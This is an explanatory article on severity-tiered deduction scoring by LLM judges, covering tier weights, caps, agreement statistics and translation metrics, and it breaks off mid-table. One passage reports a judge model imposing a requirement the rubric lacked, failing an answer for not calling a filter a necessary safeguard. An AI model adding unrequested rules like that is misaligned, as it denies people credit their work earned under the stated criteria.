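# Deduction-based scoring with severity tiers in LLM-as-judge evaluation: scale anchors, weights and agreement with human graders

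## How a language model turns errors into a score

In deduction-based scoring, a grader starts from full marks and subtracts points for each error, more for a serious error than for a slight one. Its best-known modern form comes from translation, where reviewers mark errors by type and severity under a framework called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In recent years, researchers and companies have passed much of this work to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model used this way is called a judge. It receives grading instructions, a text and often a reference answer, and returns a verdict on the text, which may come from another model, a translator or a student.

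LLM judges are faster than human graders and cost less, and early results encouraged their use. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. But choosing the better of two chat answers is a different task from scoring a single answer. An examiner with a pass mark needs a score, as does a company that publishes only translations that score at least 90. Whether a judge's scores match a person's depends partly on how the judge produces them.

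### Three ways to reach a number

Suppose a museum's notice states that the museum opens at 9 a.m. from Tuesday to Sunday, tickets cost 12 euros, and children under six enter free. A visitor asks a chatbot about the museum and gets this reply: "The museum open at 9 a.m. from Tuesday to Sunday. Tickets cost 21 euros. Children under six enter freely." The reply contains three errors: the price is wrong, "open" should be "opens", and "freely" should be "free". The grader gives separate scores for two criteria, accuracy and fluency.

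The simplest method is to ask for one overall score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the judge to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, and to explain its reasoning before giving the score. The prompt doesn't specify how much each quality counts, so the judge decides. Education researchers call this holistic scoring, as opposed to analytic scoring, where the grader assesses each criterion separately. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to LLM judges. A judge might give the museum reply a 7, but a reader couldn't tell from that score whether the price or the grammar lowered it more.

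With a checklist, the answer earns points. Somebody lists in advance what a good answer contains and gives each item a weight, and the judge marks each item pass or fail. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, divides the total weight of the passed items by the total weight of all items. A checklist for the museum might hold the opening hours (2 points), the price (3), the rule for children (2), grammatical sentences throughout (2) and a reply that is easy to follow (1). A judge who accepts "enter freely" as a statement of the rule for children gives points for the hours, that rule and ease of reading, which makes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 out of 10, or 50 out of 100. The second grammar mistake doesn't lower the score further, because the answer has already failed the grammar item on "open".

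In a deduction scheme, the answer starts with full marks, and the grader subtracts a number of points, called a deduction, for each error it identifies. This includes errors that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions.

### A deduction scheme, step by step

The judge first finds the errors. In *Rubric-as-Experts* (2026), a study of machine translation, the prompt requires a list in which each entry has three parts: the error span, which is the erroneous words copied exactly from the translation; a category; and a severity of minor, major or critical. If there are no errors, the list stays empty. The category links the error to a criterion, and the severity places it in a severity tier, a named band with a fixed point deduction called the tier weight.

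For the museum, let a minor error cost 5 points, a major one 25 and a critical one 50.

| Error span | Criterion | Severity tier | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "21 euros" | accuracy | major | 25 |
| "open" | fluency | minor | 5 |
| "freely" | fluency | minor | 5 |

Accuracy falls from 100 to 75 and fluency from 100 to 90. Each criterion also has a criterion weight, the share of the final score that it controls on paper. With 70% for accuracy and 30% for fluency, the total is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 90 = 79.5. In general form:

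total = sum over criteria of [criterion weight × (100 − sum over tiers of (tier weight × number of errors))]

Many schemes stop a criterion's score from falling below zero or cap the total after a serious error. Either rule changes how much a criterion counts in practice. The method is also used outside translation. *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (2026) has a model grade university students' handwritten solutions in science and engineering using a list of error codes, each with its own maximum deduction.

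The same reply has scored 7 out of 10, 50 out of 100 and 79.5 out of 100, and none of these is the true score. With a pass mark of 60, the reply would fail under the checklist and pass under the deduction scheme, although both graders found the same faults.

The scores in the table depend heavily on what counts as "major", so the grader needs a definition. A scale anchor is a description or worked example that explains what a score level or severity tier means. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which measures how serious the factual errors of language models are, anchors nine levels with three worked examples each. Level 2.0, a moderate error, is a substantively wrong claim that a typical reader would rely on, such as the wrong year for a major event. At 3.0, the whole response rests on a wrong central claim. At 4.0, the response presents something substantial that is made up, such as a statute or a court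 case, with no sign of doubt. The museum's ticket price probably belongs near 2.0 by these anchors. Without them, a grader could reasonably call the error major because the visitor asked about prices, or minor because it is only two swapped digits.

### Where a judge and a human part

An LLM judge and a human who follow the same scheme can still differ in whether they find an error, which criterion they assign it to, how severe they consider it, and how they apply the formula.

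A judge that overlooks "freely" gives the museum reply 81 instead of 79.5. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports similar misses, in which judges overlook requirements stated in the rubric (the written grading instructions), as well as cases in which judges impose requirements that the rubric does not contain. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a software filter because the answer had not explicitly called the filter a necessary safeguard.

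Attributing an error to a category is harder. "Enter freely" may be a slip of word form, which is a fluency error, or it may change the meaning, since children who enter freely might still have to pay. If the error is counted under accuracy at the same severity tier, the total becomes 77.5. Few studies measure attribution by itself. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar measurement, in which a judge and human annotators checked 664 rubric items and also identified the solution step each item belonged to. They agreed on whether the solution satisfied the item in 89.3% of cases, and on the step in 80.7% of cases where both had named one.

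Severity changes the museum total much more. If the judge calls the wrong price minor, the reply gets 93.5, and if it calls it critical, 62. Some of the most direct evidence that judges have trouble weighing errors comes from Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026). *RealMath-Eval* tested four models as graders of 224 answers from real high-school mathematics exams. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, differed from the expert by two points or more on 64 answers. The paper classifies 26 of these as disagreements over how heavily to penalise an error; often the judge gave credit for later steps built on a mistake. One student made an algebra slip in the second line. The judge found it and labelled it a major error, but awarded 11 points out of 14, where the expert awarded 2. On another answer, the judge identified both of the flaws that mattered and gave 10 out of 14, where the expert gave 5. These cases were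 chosen for their large gaps, so they do not show how common the pattern is, but they do show that a judge can read an answer correctly and still deduct the wrong amount.

A judge can also get the arithmetic wrong. If it ignores the criterion weights and subtracts all three museum deductions from a single 100, it reports 65. Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as a judge of Brazilian bar exams. On one essay, its item scores added up to 4.80, but it reported 4.60. On a question worth at most 1.25, it gave 2.00 after grading two sub-questions when the prompt asked for one. They did not observe such errors with o1, a stronger model. These errors are easy to fix in any case. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, argues that ordinary program code should compute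 the sum. *SaaSBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses code to clip any score above the allowed maximum.

Differences on individual questions can also cancel out, so that the totals match even though the graders disagree. In the study by Pires and colleagues, o1 and the human examiners both gave a labour-law exam 8.15 out of 10. However, o1 gave 0.40 more than the examiners for the essay and 0.60 less for the last question, and small differences elsewhere made up the rest.

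### Measuring agreement

For categorical verdicts, such as pass or fail, or minor, major and critical, the simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two graders chose the same label. It can make agreement look better than it is when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose a human and a judge each label the same 100 errors, both calling 90 minor and 10 major, and they agree on 84 minor and 4 major ones. Percent agreement is 88%, but the judge labelled only four of the human's ten major errors as major. Two graders who assigned labels at random in the same proportions would be expected to agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

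Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, that is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about .33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. In practice, kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 matched the reference labels of MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, 83.6% of the time with ties excluded, and puts its kappa at .457. Many papers describe ranges of kappa with words such as "moderate" or "substantial", but James notes that not all researchers accept the thresholds. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with any number of graders and with missing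 ratings.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements alike, so confusing minor with critical counts the same as confusing minor with major. Quadratically weighted kappa penalises a disagreement by the square of its distance, so one tier apart counts 1 and two tiers apart counts 4. This suits ordered tiers but assumes they are evenly spaced, and tier weights often are not. With the museum's deductions of 5, 25 and 50, mistaking minor for major shifts a criterion by 20 points and mistaking minor for critical shifts it by 45, which is 2.25 times as much rather than 4 times.

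Agreement on error spans needs a different measure because the graders have no fixed list of items to agree on. Researchers treat one grader's spans as the reference and compute an F1 score, which combines the share of reference spans the other grader found with the share of the other grader's spans that were in the reference.

Some statistics for numerical scores measure whether two graders' scores rise and fall together, and others measure how close the scores are. The difference matters a great deal for deduction schemes. Suppose a human scores five answers 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a judge always gives 10 points less. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, is exactly 1. So are Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, which use only the order. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that both graders put in the same order, is 100%.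 (Without ties, Kendall's figure is twice the pairwise accuracy minus one.) But the two graders never give the same score, and with a pass mark of 60, the second answer passes with the human's 60 and fails with the judge's 50.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) for absolute agreement registers the offset. It divides the variation due to real differences between the texts by the total variation, and the total includes constant gaps between graders. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, use this form for a single grader:

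ICC = (T − E) / (T + (k − 1)E + (k/n)(G − E))

Here n is the number of texts and k the number of graders, while T, G and E are the mean squares (a standard measure of variation) between texts, between graders, and in what remains. For the five answers, T is 500, G is 250 and E is 0, so the ICC is 500 / (500 + 0.4 × 250), or .83. Another version of the ICC, for consistency, ignores constant gaps between graders and would again give 1. A paper that reports "the ICC" without naming the version leaves out whether such gaps counted as disagreement.

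The ICC depends on how far apart the texts are. If the human's five scores were 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, the same 10-point offset would swamp the differences between the answers:

| Statistic | Human scores 50 to 90, judge 10 lower | Human scores 78 to 82, judge 10 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Mean absolute error | 10 points | 10 points |
| Pearson, Spearman and Kendall | 1 | 1 |
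| Pairwise accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| ICC, absolute agreement | .83 | .05 |

Mean absolute error, the average distance between the two graders' scores, is therefore useful to report alongside the ICC. On a 0–5 scale, Li and colleagues found that judges and humans differed by almost the same average amount when rating summaries as when rating sentence similarity, about 10% of the scale in both cases. But the ICC was .58 for the summaries and .91 for sentence similarity.

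A judge that is "always lower" is a simplified example of how real judges behave. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports essay judges with similar correlations to human scores whose average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A judge can also match the human average but misjudge individual answers. In *BenGER*, a benchmark of German legal reasoning (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), the judge's average was within a hundredth of a point of the human average on a 100-point scale, but its scores for single solutions were off by 10.8 points on average.

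Correlation is still useful for ranking systems, because a constant offset doesn't change their order. Huynh and colleagues chose Kendall's statistic because judges often compress or shift the scale relative to humans, which doesn't change the order. An offset does matter when scores are compared with a pass mark, and Nagl points out that a correlation of one is compatible with every grade being three points too high. Agreement also depends on the level of comparison. Segment-level figures compare scores for single texts, while system-level figures compare the average scores of whole systems, and averaging cancels many individual errors. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, the judge's kappa with experts on single rubric items was .589, while Nagl lists a Kendall's correlation of .80 for its ranking of models. Without ties, that would mean the same order for nine in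 ten pairs of models.

### Why human agreement is the yardstick

There is no objective measure of how serious an error such as a wrong ticket price is, so the closest thing to a check on an LLM judge's score is a competent person's score. But competent people disagree. Nagl cites an exercise in which 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German law exams without a point scheme. On an 18-point scale, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. An LLM judge that differs from one such grader by three points may therefore differ no more than a second grader would.

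The same agreement figure can therefore be good or bad, depending on how well human graders agree with one another. *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests operational planning, accepts a judge only if its kappa with the expert majority is at least as high as the experts' average kappa with one another. The chosen judge reached .54, compared with .43 among the experts. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where people and a judge looked for undesirable behaviour in chatbot replies, the judge's kappa with humans was .71 and the humans' kappa with each other was .76. On the mathematics exams, the judges agreed with the expert far less than a second person did. When a second person regraded 50 of the answers for Mao and colleagues, the two human scores matched exactly in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more. No judge matched the expert on more than 38% of the full set. People could apply the rubric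 consistently, so its vagueness cannot explain the gap.

Such comparisons are easy to bias by accident. The average of several graders is more reliable than any one of them, so a judge will usually look better when compared with the average. In a study of 17 American law professors that Nagl reports, the reliability of a single professor's grades was .58 and that of the mean of all 17 was .96. *MA-Bench* has a mild form of this problem because it compares the judge with a majority but the experts with each other.

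*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) takes each human annotator in turn and tests whether the judge matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does, with an allowance for the judge's lower cost. If the judge wins against at least half of the humans, the test supports using it in their place. In *BenGER*, two of six judges passed on solutions written by people. But with only five human reviewers, the 95% interval for the main judge's winning rate ran from .15 to .95, which is too wide to settle much. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead tests whether the members of a mixed panel of humans and models agree with each other no worse than the members of an all-human panel.

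A judge can pass either test and still grade badly. *AltRA-Test* acknowledges that where human agreement is very low, a pass does not show that the labels contain any useful signal, and that the test cannot detect errors shared by humans and the model. James notes that human agreement is not a strict ceiling on a judge's performance, since a judge might apply a written rule more consistently than tired people do. An outvoted grader may also have a point. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar-exam answers in which the grading regulation did not address an issue and three examiners split over it. Of 26 judges, 22 scored in line with the majority's reading or close to it, and none reproduced the minority's reading, which was also defensible.

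## The arithmetic of deductions, caps and weights

Two graders can mark the same errors in a text and still give it different scores if one deducts 25 points for a major error and the other deducts 10. This difference comes from the scoring formula, whose effects can be worked out without data on how well people or LLM judges grade. For each criterion, the formula multiplies the number of errors in each severity tier by that tier's weight, then subtracts the total from a maximum score.

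### Tier weights as exchange rates

With the museum's tier weights of 5, 25 and 50, one major error deducts as many points as five minor ones, and one critical error as many as ten minor ones. Anyone who adopts these weights accepts that a reply with a wrong ticket price, a major error, is just as bad as a reply with five minor errors.

The ratio of the major-error deduction to the minor-error deduction can decide which of two texts scores higher. Suppose text A contains one major error, text B contains four minor ones, and each minor error deducts 1 point, so B loses 4 points. If a major error deducts 5 points, B scores higher. If it deducts 3, A scores higher, even though the graders agree about every error in both texts.

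Multiplying all the tier weights by the same number changes the scores but not the ranking. If the museum deducted 2, 10 and 20 points instead, the reply would score 91.8 rather than 79.5.

### Floors, long answers and double charges

Most schemes don't let scores fall below zero. In the museum scheme, a criterion reaches zero after four major errors, so an answer with four wrong prices scores the same as one with nine, and a developer who fixes five of the nine sees no improvement in the score. The floor also distorts averages. Suppose a chatbot gives ten replies and makes ten major errors of accuracy. If each reply contains one error, the average accuracy score is 75. If all ten errors fall in one reply, that reply scores 0, the others score 100, and the average is 90. Without the floor, the bad reply would score −150 and the average would still be 75.

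The score also depends on whether the floor applies to each criterion or only to the total. If each criterion has its own floor, poor grammar can remove at most the 30 points that fluency controls, so a reply with perfect accuracy and thirty minor fluency errors scores 70. If only the total has a floor, the same reply scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55 and fails at a pass mark of 60.

Simply adding up deductions penalises longer answers. A chatbot that makes one minor error per hundred words loses 10 points on a 200-word answer and 50 on a 1,000-word answer, so it can raise its score by writing less. Length normalisation, which divides the deductions by the number of words or sentences, removes that incentive. But it also makes the deduction for a wrong price a fifth as large in the 1,000-word answer as in the 200-word one, although the error misleads the visitor just as badly.

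An error can also lower the score by more than its tier weight if the grader deducts for it twice. If the judge lists "freely" as a minor error under both fluency and accuracy, the museum total falls from 79.5 to 76. The same thing happens within a criterion when the grader deducts for each consequence of one mistake, such as every later line that uses a number the student copied wrongly. Some schemes address this explicitly. The translation benchmark DiscoX, for example, removes duplicate errors before it computes a score.

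### Caps

Adding up deductions lets strength in one criterion make up for failure in another. If the judge labels the wrong ticket price critical, the museum reply scores 62 and still passes. Under a cap that limits the total to 50 after any critical error, the reply fails however good its grammar is. But the cap also makes the score depend more on the severity label, since changing the price error from major to critical then lowers the total by 29.5 points instead of 17.5.

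A cap does nothing if the deductions have already brought the score down that far, and it is easy to write one that never applies. *PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated patient for practising mental-health interviews. Two LLM judges checked its answers, and those of four earlier simulated patients, against fixed patient profiles. One criterion, clinical grounding, covers whether the profile supports what the patient says about symptoms and history. The score starts at 5 and loses 0.8 points for each answer whose worst error is minor, 1.8 if it is material (the middle tier) and 3.0 if it is severe. Counting only the worst error in an answer avoids some double-counting. Each faulty answer after the first loses another 0.2, and the score can't fall below 1. There are also two caps: any severe error limits the score to 2, and material errors in two or more answers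 limit it to 2.5. Neither cap can lower a score, because one severe error already reduces it to 2 and material errors in two answers reduce it to 1.2.

For clinical grounding, neither cap changes a score. One severe error already leaves 5 − 3.0 = 2, and two material errors leave 5 − 3.6 − 0.2 = 1.2. A second criterion, which penalises unsupported precision such as an invented duration, has the same caps but deducts only 1.6 for a material error and 2.5 for a severe one. A single severe error would leave 2.5, so the cap lowers the score to 2. If a second answer also contains an error, the score is at most 1.5 even without the cap. So only one of the four combinations of cap and criterion affects scores, and only for a patient with exactly one faulty answer.

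Scores reach the floor far more easily in this scheme. Five answers with one minor error each together lose 4.8 points, enough to reach the bottom of the scale, and each interview contains 25 answers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties depend on the length of the dialogue. Every simulated patient gave 25 answers, so the comparison between them is fair in this respect, but their scores would not be comparable with one from a ten-answer interview.

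### What a judge's mistakes cost

Suppose a rubric deducts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one. A judge finds 80% of the major errors and labels a fifth of those it finds as minor. Out of 100 major errors, the judge then deducts 5 points for 64, 1 point for 16 and nothing for 20. The average deduction for a major error is 0.64 × 5 + 0.16 × 1 = 3.36 points.

The shortfall of 1.64 points applies to every major error, so the total grows with the number of major errors. A text with none gets the right score, while a text with five scores 8.2 points too high. This compresses the lower end of the scale. The judge's scores may still correlate well with a human's, but the texts it overrates most are the ones that should fail.

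With weights of 10 to 1, the same judge deducts 6.56 points on average for a major error. That is 66% of the full deduction, compared with 67% before. But the standard deviation, the typical distance of a single result from the average, has more than doubled, from 2.2 points to 4.6. The judge still deducts 1 point for a minor error, so the noise from a single major error can now hide a real difference of four minor ones.

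Labeling minor errors as major distorts the score even more. Suppose the judge finds every minor error but labels one in ten of them major. The average deduction for a minor error is then 1.4 points at a 5 to 1 weighting and 1.9 at 10 to 1. The table also gives the result for a text with one major and four minor errors, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

| | 5 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
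| One major error: correct deduction | 5 | 10 |
| Judge's average deduction | 3.36 | 6.56 |
| Standard deviation | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| One minor error: correct deduction | 1 | 1 |
| Judge's average deduction | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Standard deviation | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| One major and four minor errors: correct deduction | 9 | 14 |
| Judge's average deduction | 8.96 | 14.16 |
| Standard deviation | 3.3 | 7.1 |

For the text with five errors, the judge's score is almost exactly right on average at both ratios, because its leniency towards the major error cancels its harshness towards the minor ones. A single score is still typically off by 3.3 points at the shallower ratio and 7.1 at the steeper one. A steep ratio can still be appropriate, since a wrong drug dose may well be worse than ten typing errors, but it needs a judge with reliable severity labels.

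*PsyInterviewee* illustrates how quickly small differences between judges add up. Its two judges, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, graded the same interviews under the same rules. For one of the older simulated patients, Qwen's average for clinical grounding was 2.69 and DeepSeek's was 1.12. In a single interview, each extra answer with a minor error lowers the score by a full point, including the surcharge, so objecting to just two more of the 25 answers can produce a gap of about that size. No mental-health expert reviewed the judgements, so we don't know which judge was more accurate.

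### What a criterion weighs in practice

A criterion on which all answers score the same can't affect their order, even if it has 70% of the weight, as accuracy does in the museum score. Suppose a company uses these weights to compare a large number of chatbots, and the standard deviation is 3 points for accuracy scores and 15 for fluency scores. Accuracy contributes 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points of spread to the total, and fluency contributes 0.3 × 15 = 4.5. If the two criteria are uncorrelated, the total correlates at .42 with accuracy and at .91 with fluency, so the ranking depends mainly on fluency, although the company meant it to depend mainly on accuracy.

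A criterion's effective weight is its actual influence on the differences between scores. When criteria are uncorrelated, it depends on the criterion's assigned weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. When criteria rise and fall together, each also carries some of the others' influence.

A criterion can lose all its effective weight when its scores sit at the floor of the scale. The overall truthfulness score in *PsyInterviewee* gives 60% to clinical grounding, 20% to the criterion for unsupported precision and 20% to consistency over the interview. When DeepSeek graded an older simulated patient called PSYCHE on 30 profiles, every clinical grounding score was the minimum of 1 and every consistency score was the maximum of 5. The precision scores had a standard deviation of 1.121, and the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.2 × 1.121, or 0.224. All the variation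 in the overall score therefore came from the precision criterion, despite the 60% weight on grounding. For the new simulated patient, grounding scores did vary, and grounding had by far the largest influence under the same judge and weights.

Overlap between criteria has a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues also measure how well the simulated patient adapts to the interviewer, by averaging four equally weighted criteria. Two of the four are calculated from the length of the patient's answers, so length determines half of this score even though each criterion counts for only a quarter. The new system came first under both judges, but it no longer did when the researchers gave the two length criteria no weight.

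One remedy is to standardise each criterion before weighting it, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The nominal weights then match the spread each criterion contributes. However, an answer's score now depends on which other answers are in the set, so standardised scores are of little use with a fixed pass mark.

### When equal weights are good enough

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that exact weights often matter less than one would expect. Multiple regression fits weights to data so that a weighted sum predicts an outcome as well as possible. Wainer (1976) proved in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* that, under very general conditions, equal weights can replace the fitted ones with almost no loss of accuracy and are more robust.

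*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) collects practical examples, including one in which the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students were predicted from ten measures, such as test scores and peer ratings. Predictions by other students at the same university correlated with the real grades at .33 on average. Weighted sums of the measures reached .51 when the weights were random but had the correct signs, and .60 when the weights were equal. Fitted weights reached .69 on the data used to fit them but only .57 in cross-validation, which tests the weights on data not used for fitting.

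This happens because of what Dawes calls a flat maximum, meaning that small changes to the weights near their best values barely change the output. Take two standardised, uncorrelated criteria, X and Y. The sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y reverse the priorities, yet they correlate at .80. If X and Y correlate at r, the correlation between the sums is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r), which is .93 for r = .5. Moving from the museum's 70/30 split to 50/50 matters even less, since the two totals correlate at .93 for uncorrelated criteria and .97 for r = .5.

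The argument has conditions, and grading doesn't always meet them:

- The criteria must be on a common scale. Dawes calls it nonsensical to give equal weights to test scores and grade averages without standardising them first.
- Each criterion must point in a known direction, so that a higher score is always better, whatever the other scores are.
- The criteria must not work against each other. At r = −.5, the correlation between the 70/30 and 50/50 totals drops to .82. Completeness and brevity could easily be such a pair.
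- Fitted weights win when there is enough data. Dawes puts the threshold at 15 to 20 observations per predictor. The example with the students had 9. In another, with 861 psychiatric patients and 11 test scores, fitted weights reached .46 in cross-validation and equal weights only .34.

These figures are all correlations, so they concern the order of the answers. Critics at the time objected that correlation ignores the consequences of wrong decisions. Dawes replied that most such decisions select the best from a set of candidates, which requires only a good ranking. His reply doesn't apply to a pass mark, because a change of weights can move an answer across it without changing the answer's rank.

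The argument for equal weights does not justify deducting the same amount for minor and major errors, because raw error counts are not standardised. If the number of minor errors varies five times as much from text to text as the number of major errors, deducting 5 points per major error and 1 per minor error weights the tiers equally, since both then contribute the same spread to the scores.

Dawes also argues that experts are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it, a claim that favours deduction schemes more than his argument about weights might suggest. In a study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did. A scheme in which the judge lists errors and a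 program adds them up divides the work in the same way. Evidence about doctors can't settle whether language models are also worse at combining information.

### Working backwards from the score

Equal weights may rank answers well overall, but they can't enforce a requirement such as "one wrong figure must always lower the score by at least ten points". Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from such requirements in *ParseBench-2* and then search for a formula that meets them. Their benchmark tests document parsers, programs that turn pages into text and tables for language models to use. Older metrics often average over the whole page, so serious errors barely change the score. One such metric gave 98.7 out of 100 to a table of 459 cells with ten wrong numbers.

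The researchers first wrote a severity policy that lists required score drops. A critical error, which can mislead a reader, must lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least 10 points. A major error, such as a missing value that leaves a visible gap, must lower it by at least 5 points, and a minor error by 1 to 25. Harmless changes, such as a different way of encoding the same table, must not lower the score.

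To test a metric against the policy, the researchers took correct transcriptions and introduced a single kind of change into each, such as replacing $4,200 with $4,700 on a form. The difference between the scores before and after shows how much the metric deducts for that change. The policy covers 240 types of error and 90 harmless variations, but the researchers left 24 of the error types out of the grading because their severity was debatable. The main comparison used 16,059 such scenarios on real pages.

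Coding agents then revised the metrics, and the researchers kept a revision only if it brought the score drops closer to the targets and every scenario that already met its target still did. At one stage, the table metric scored a misplaced decimal point, such as 3.5 for 35, as a change of wording. After a revision, the share of test tables on which this error lowered the score by at least ten points rose from 56% to 98%.

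The resulting score is the lower of two numbers. One measures how much of the page's content the parser recovered. The other, which Doulcet and colleagues call a severity cap, is itself a deduction score:

cap = 100 − 10 × critical errors − 5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

The cap can't fall below zero, and minor errors together can't lower it by more than 15 points. Ten minor errors lower the cap as much as one critical error, but minor errors after the fifteenth have no further effect, so no number of typos can lower it as much as two wrong figures.

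The formula accounts for length in a way that avoids both problems described above. The first error in each tier always counts at its full tier weight. On long pages, the weight of each later error is multiplied by K/N, where N is the length of the page and K is a constant, 400 tokens (words or parts of words) for running text. Five wrong numbers on a page of 1,200 tokens count as 1 + 4 × 400/1,200 = 2.33 critical errors, which gives a cap of 76.7. On a page of 300 tokens, all five count in full and the cap is 50. For tables, K is 80 cells. The ten wrong numbers that lowered the score by 1.3 points under the older metric would lower the cap to about 74, as long as no column contains more than two of them.

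That last condition is necessary because the formula counts three or more errors of the same tier in one column as a single column error, since they probably share a cause. This prevents one misread column from ruining the score. But if a column error lowers the cap by the same amount as a cell error, three wrong numbers in a column lower the cap less than two do, even though the content score still falls.

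Doulcet and colleagues score how well a metric follows the policy. The score starts at 100 and falls as the share of scenarios that miss their target rises. Critical, major and minor errors have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and harmless changes count for as much as all three combined.

| Policy compliance | Content score alone | Cap alone | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52.2 | 88.3 | 88.5 |
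| Formatting | 40.7 | 86.5 | 86.6 |
| Tables | 50.0 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| Charts | 46.4 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
| Forms | 20.4 | 97.2 | 97.2 |

On tables, adding the cap raises compliance from 50.0 to 87.8, but the deductions alone reach 87.5. The tier weights of 10 and 5 equal the minimum drops in the policy, so the program meets the target whenever it detects a planted error and puts it in the right tier. In effect, the compliance figure measures how well the program detects and classifies errors. Depending on the parser, the cap set the final score on 36% to 57% of pages, and on at least three quarters of the forms.

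The results show that a formula can follow stated priorities closely, but the researchers chose those priorities themselves. They describe the policy as expert judgement rather than measurement, and they developed the metrics on the same scenarios they used for the comparison. They also work for LlamaIndex, whose parser took first place. No independent human graders scored the pages, and the metrics are mostly ordinary code that compares a parser's output with a correct version.

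A language model acted as judge only in a separate, smaller test. Claude Haiku 5.5 was given a page and two transcriptions, and chose the more faithful one or declared a tie. It usually preferred a correct transcription to a faulty one. When both contained errors, it chose the one with the more severe error in 29% of comparisons. When two versions differed only in a harmless way, it often chose one instead of declaring a tie. The test used one page per error type and one judgement per comparison. The researchers used a published prompt without adapting it to their policy, so some of the 29% may reflect different priorities rather than a failure to identify the worse error.

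## Severity-weighted scoring in translation evaluation

Machine translation researchers usually deduct 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error and 25 for a segment (a sentence or short passage scored on its own) that is too garbled to analyse. Human annotators used these weights first, and developers later built them into prompts for LLM judges.

### Where the weights come from

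Freitag, Foster and colleagues proposed the weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) for a large study at Google. Professional translators marked errors in ten English–German and ten Chinese–English translations of the same news texts. Machines produced most of the translations, and people produced two or three per language pair. A phrase left in the source language counted as an ordinary accuracy error, either major or minor, rather than a 25-point deduction.

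Earlier MQM guidelines had recommended 1, 10 and 100 points for minor, major and critical errors. Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical tier because they expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. They fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10. For each weight, they resampled the data to see how stable the system ranking was. A weight of 5 best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. They did not test whether readers consider a major error five times as bad as a minor one.

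They justified the other two weights differently. Minor punctuation errors affect the look of a text but not its meaning, and software can easily correct them. The 25 points equal five major errors, the worst possible score because annotators could mark at most five errors per segment.

The exact ratio hardly affects the ranking in this study. With 3 points per major error instead of 5, the published averages give practically the same order in both language pairs. In the Chinese–English data, each system's translations lose an average of 0.74 to 0.82 points per segment for minor errors and 2.71 to 5.08 for major errors. The minor-error deductions vary too little between systems to affect the ranking much.

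Annotators differed in strictness even though they used the same weights. Each of the six Chinese–English annotators graded about the same number of segments from every system, but the harshest deducted an average of 6.27 points per segment and the most lenient 3.50.

### Calculating a score or asking for one

Once annotators have marked the errors in a translation, a formula can calculate the score, or the annotators can choose it themselves. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESA, a protocol in which annotators choose the score. They mark each error as minor or major, without a category, and then score the segment from 0 to 100, with anchors at 0, 33, 66 and 100. A score of 66, for example, means the translation keeps most of the meaning and has few grammar mistakes. ESA has since become the standard human evaluation at the annual Conference on Machine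 Translation (WMT), which also runs contests for automatic graders.

Kocmi and colleagues compared the protocols on 13 English–German translations of the same texts, 12 by machines and one by a person. Two groups of annotators used ESA, and a third group, with MQM experience, used MQM. ESA and the new MQM evaluation each put 94.9% of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier MQM evaluation by WMT, which the researchers used as the reference.

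For single segments, the researchers calculated a second score from the errors the ESA annotators had marked, with 5 points per major error and 1 per minor error. The table gives Kendall's correlation with the reference.

| Annotators | Score they chose | Score calculated from their marked errors |
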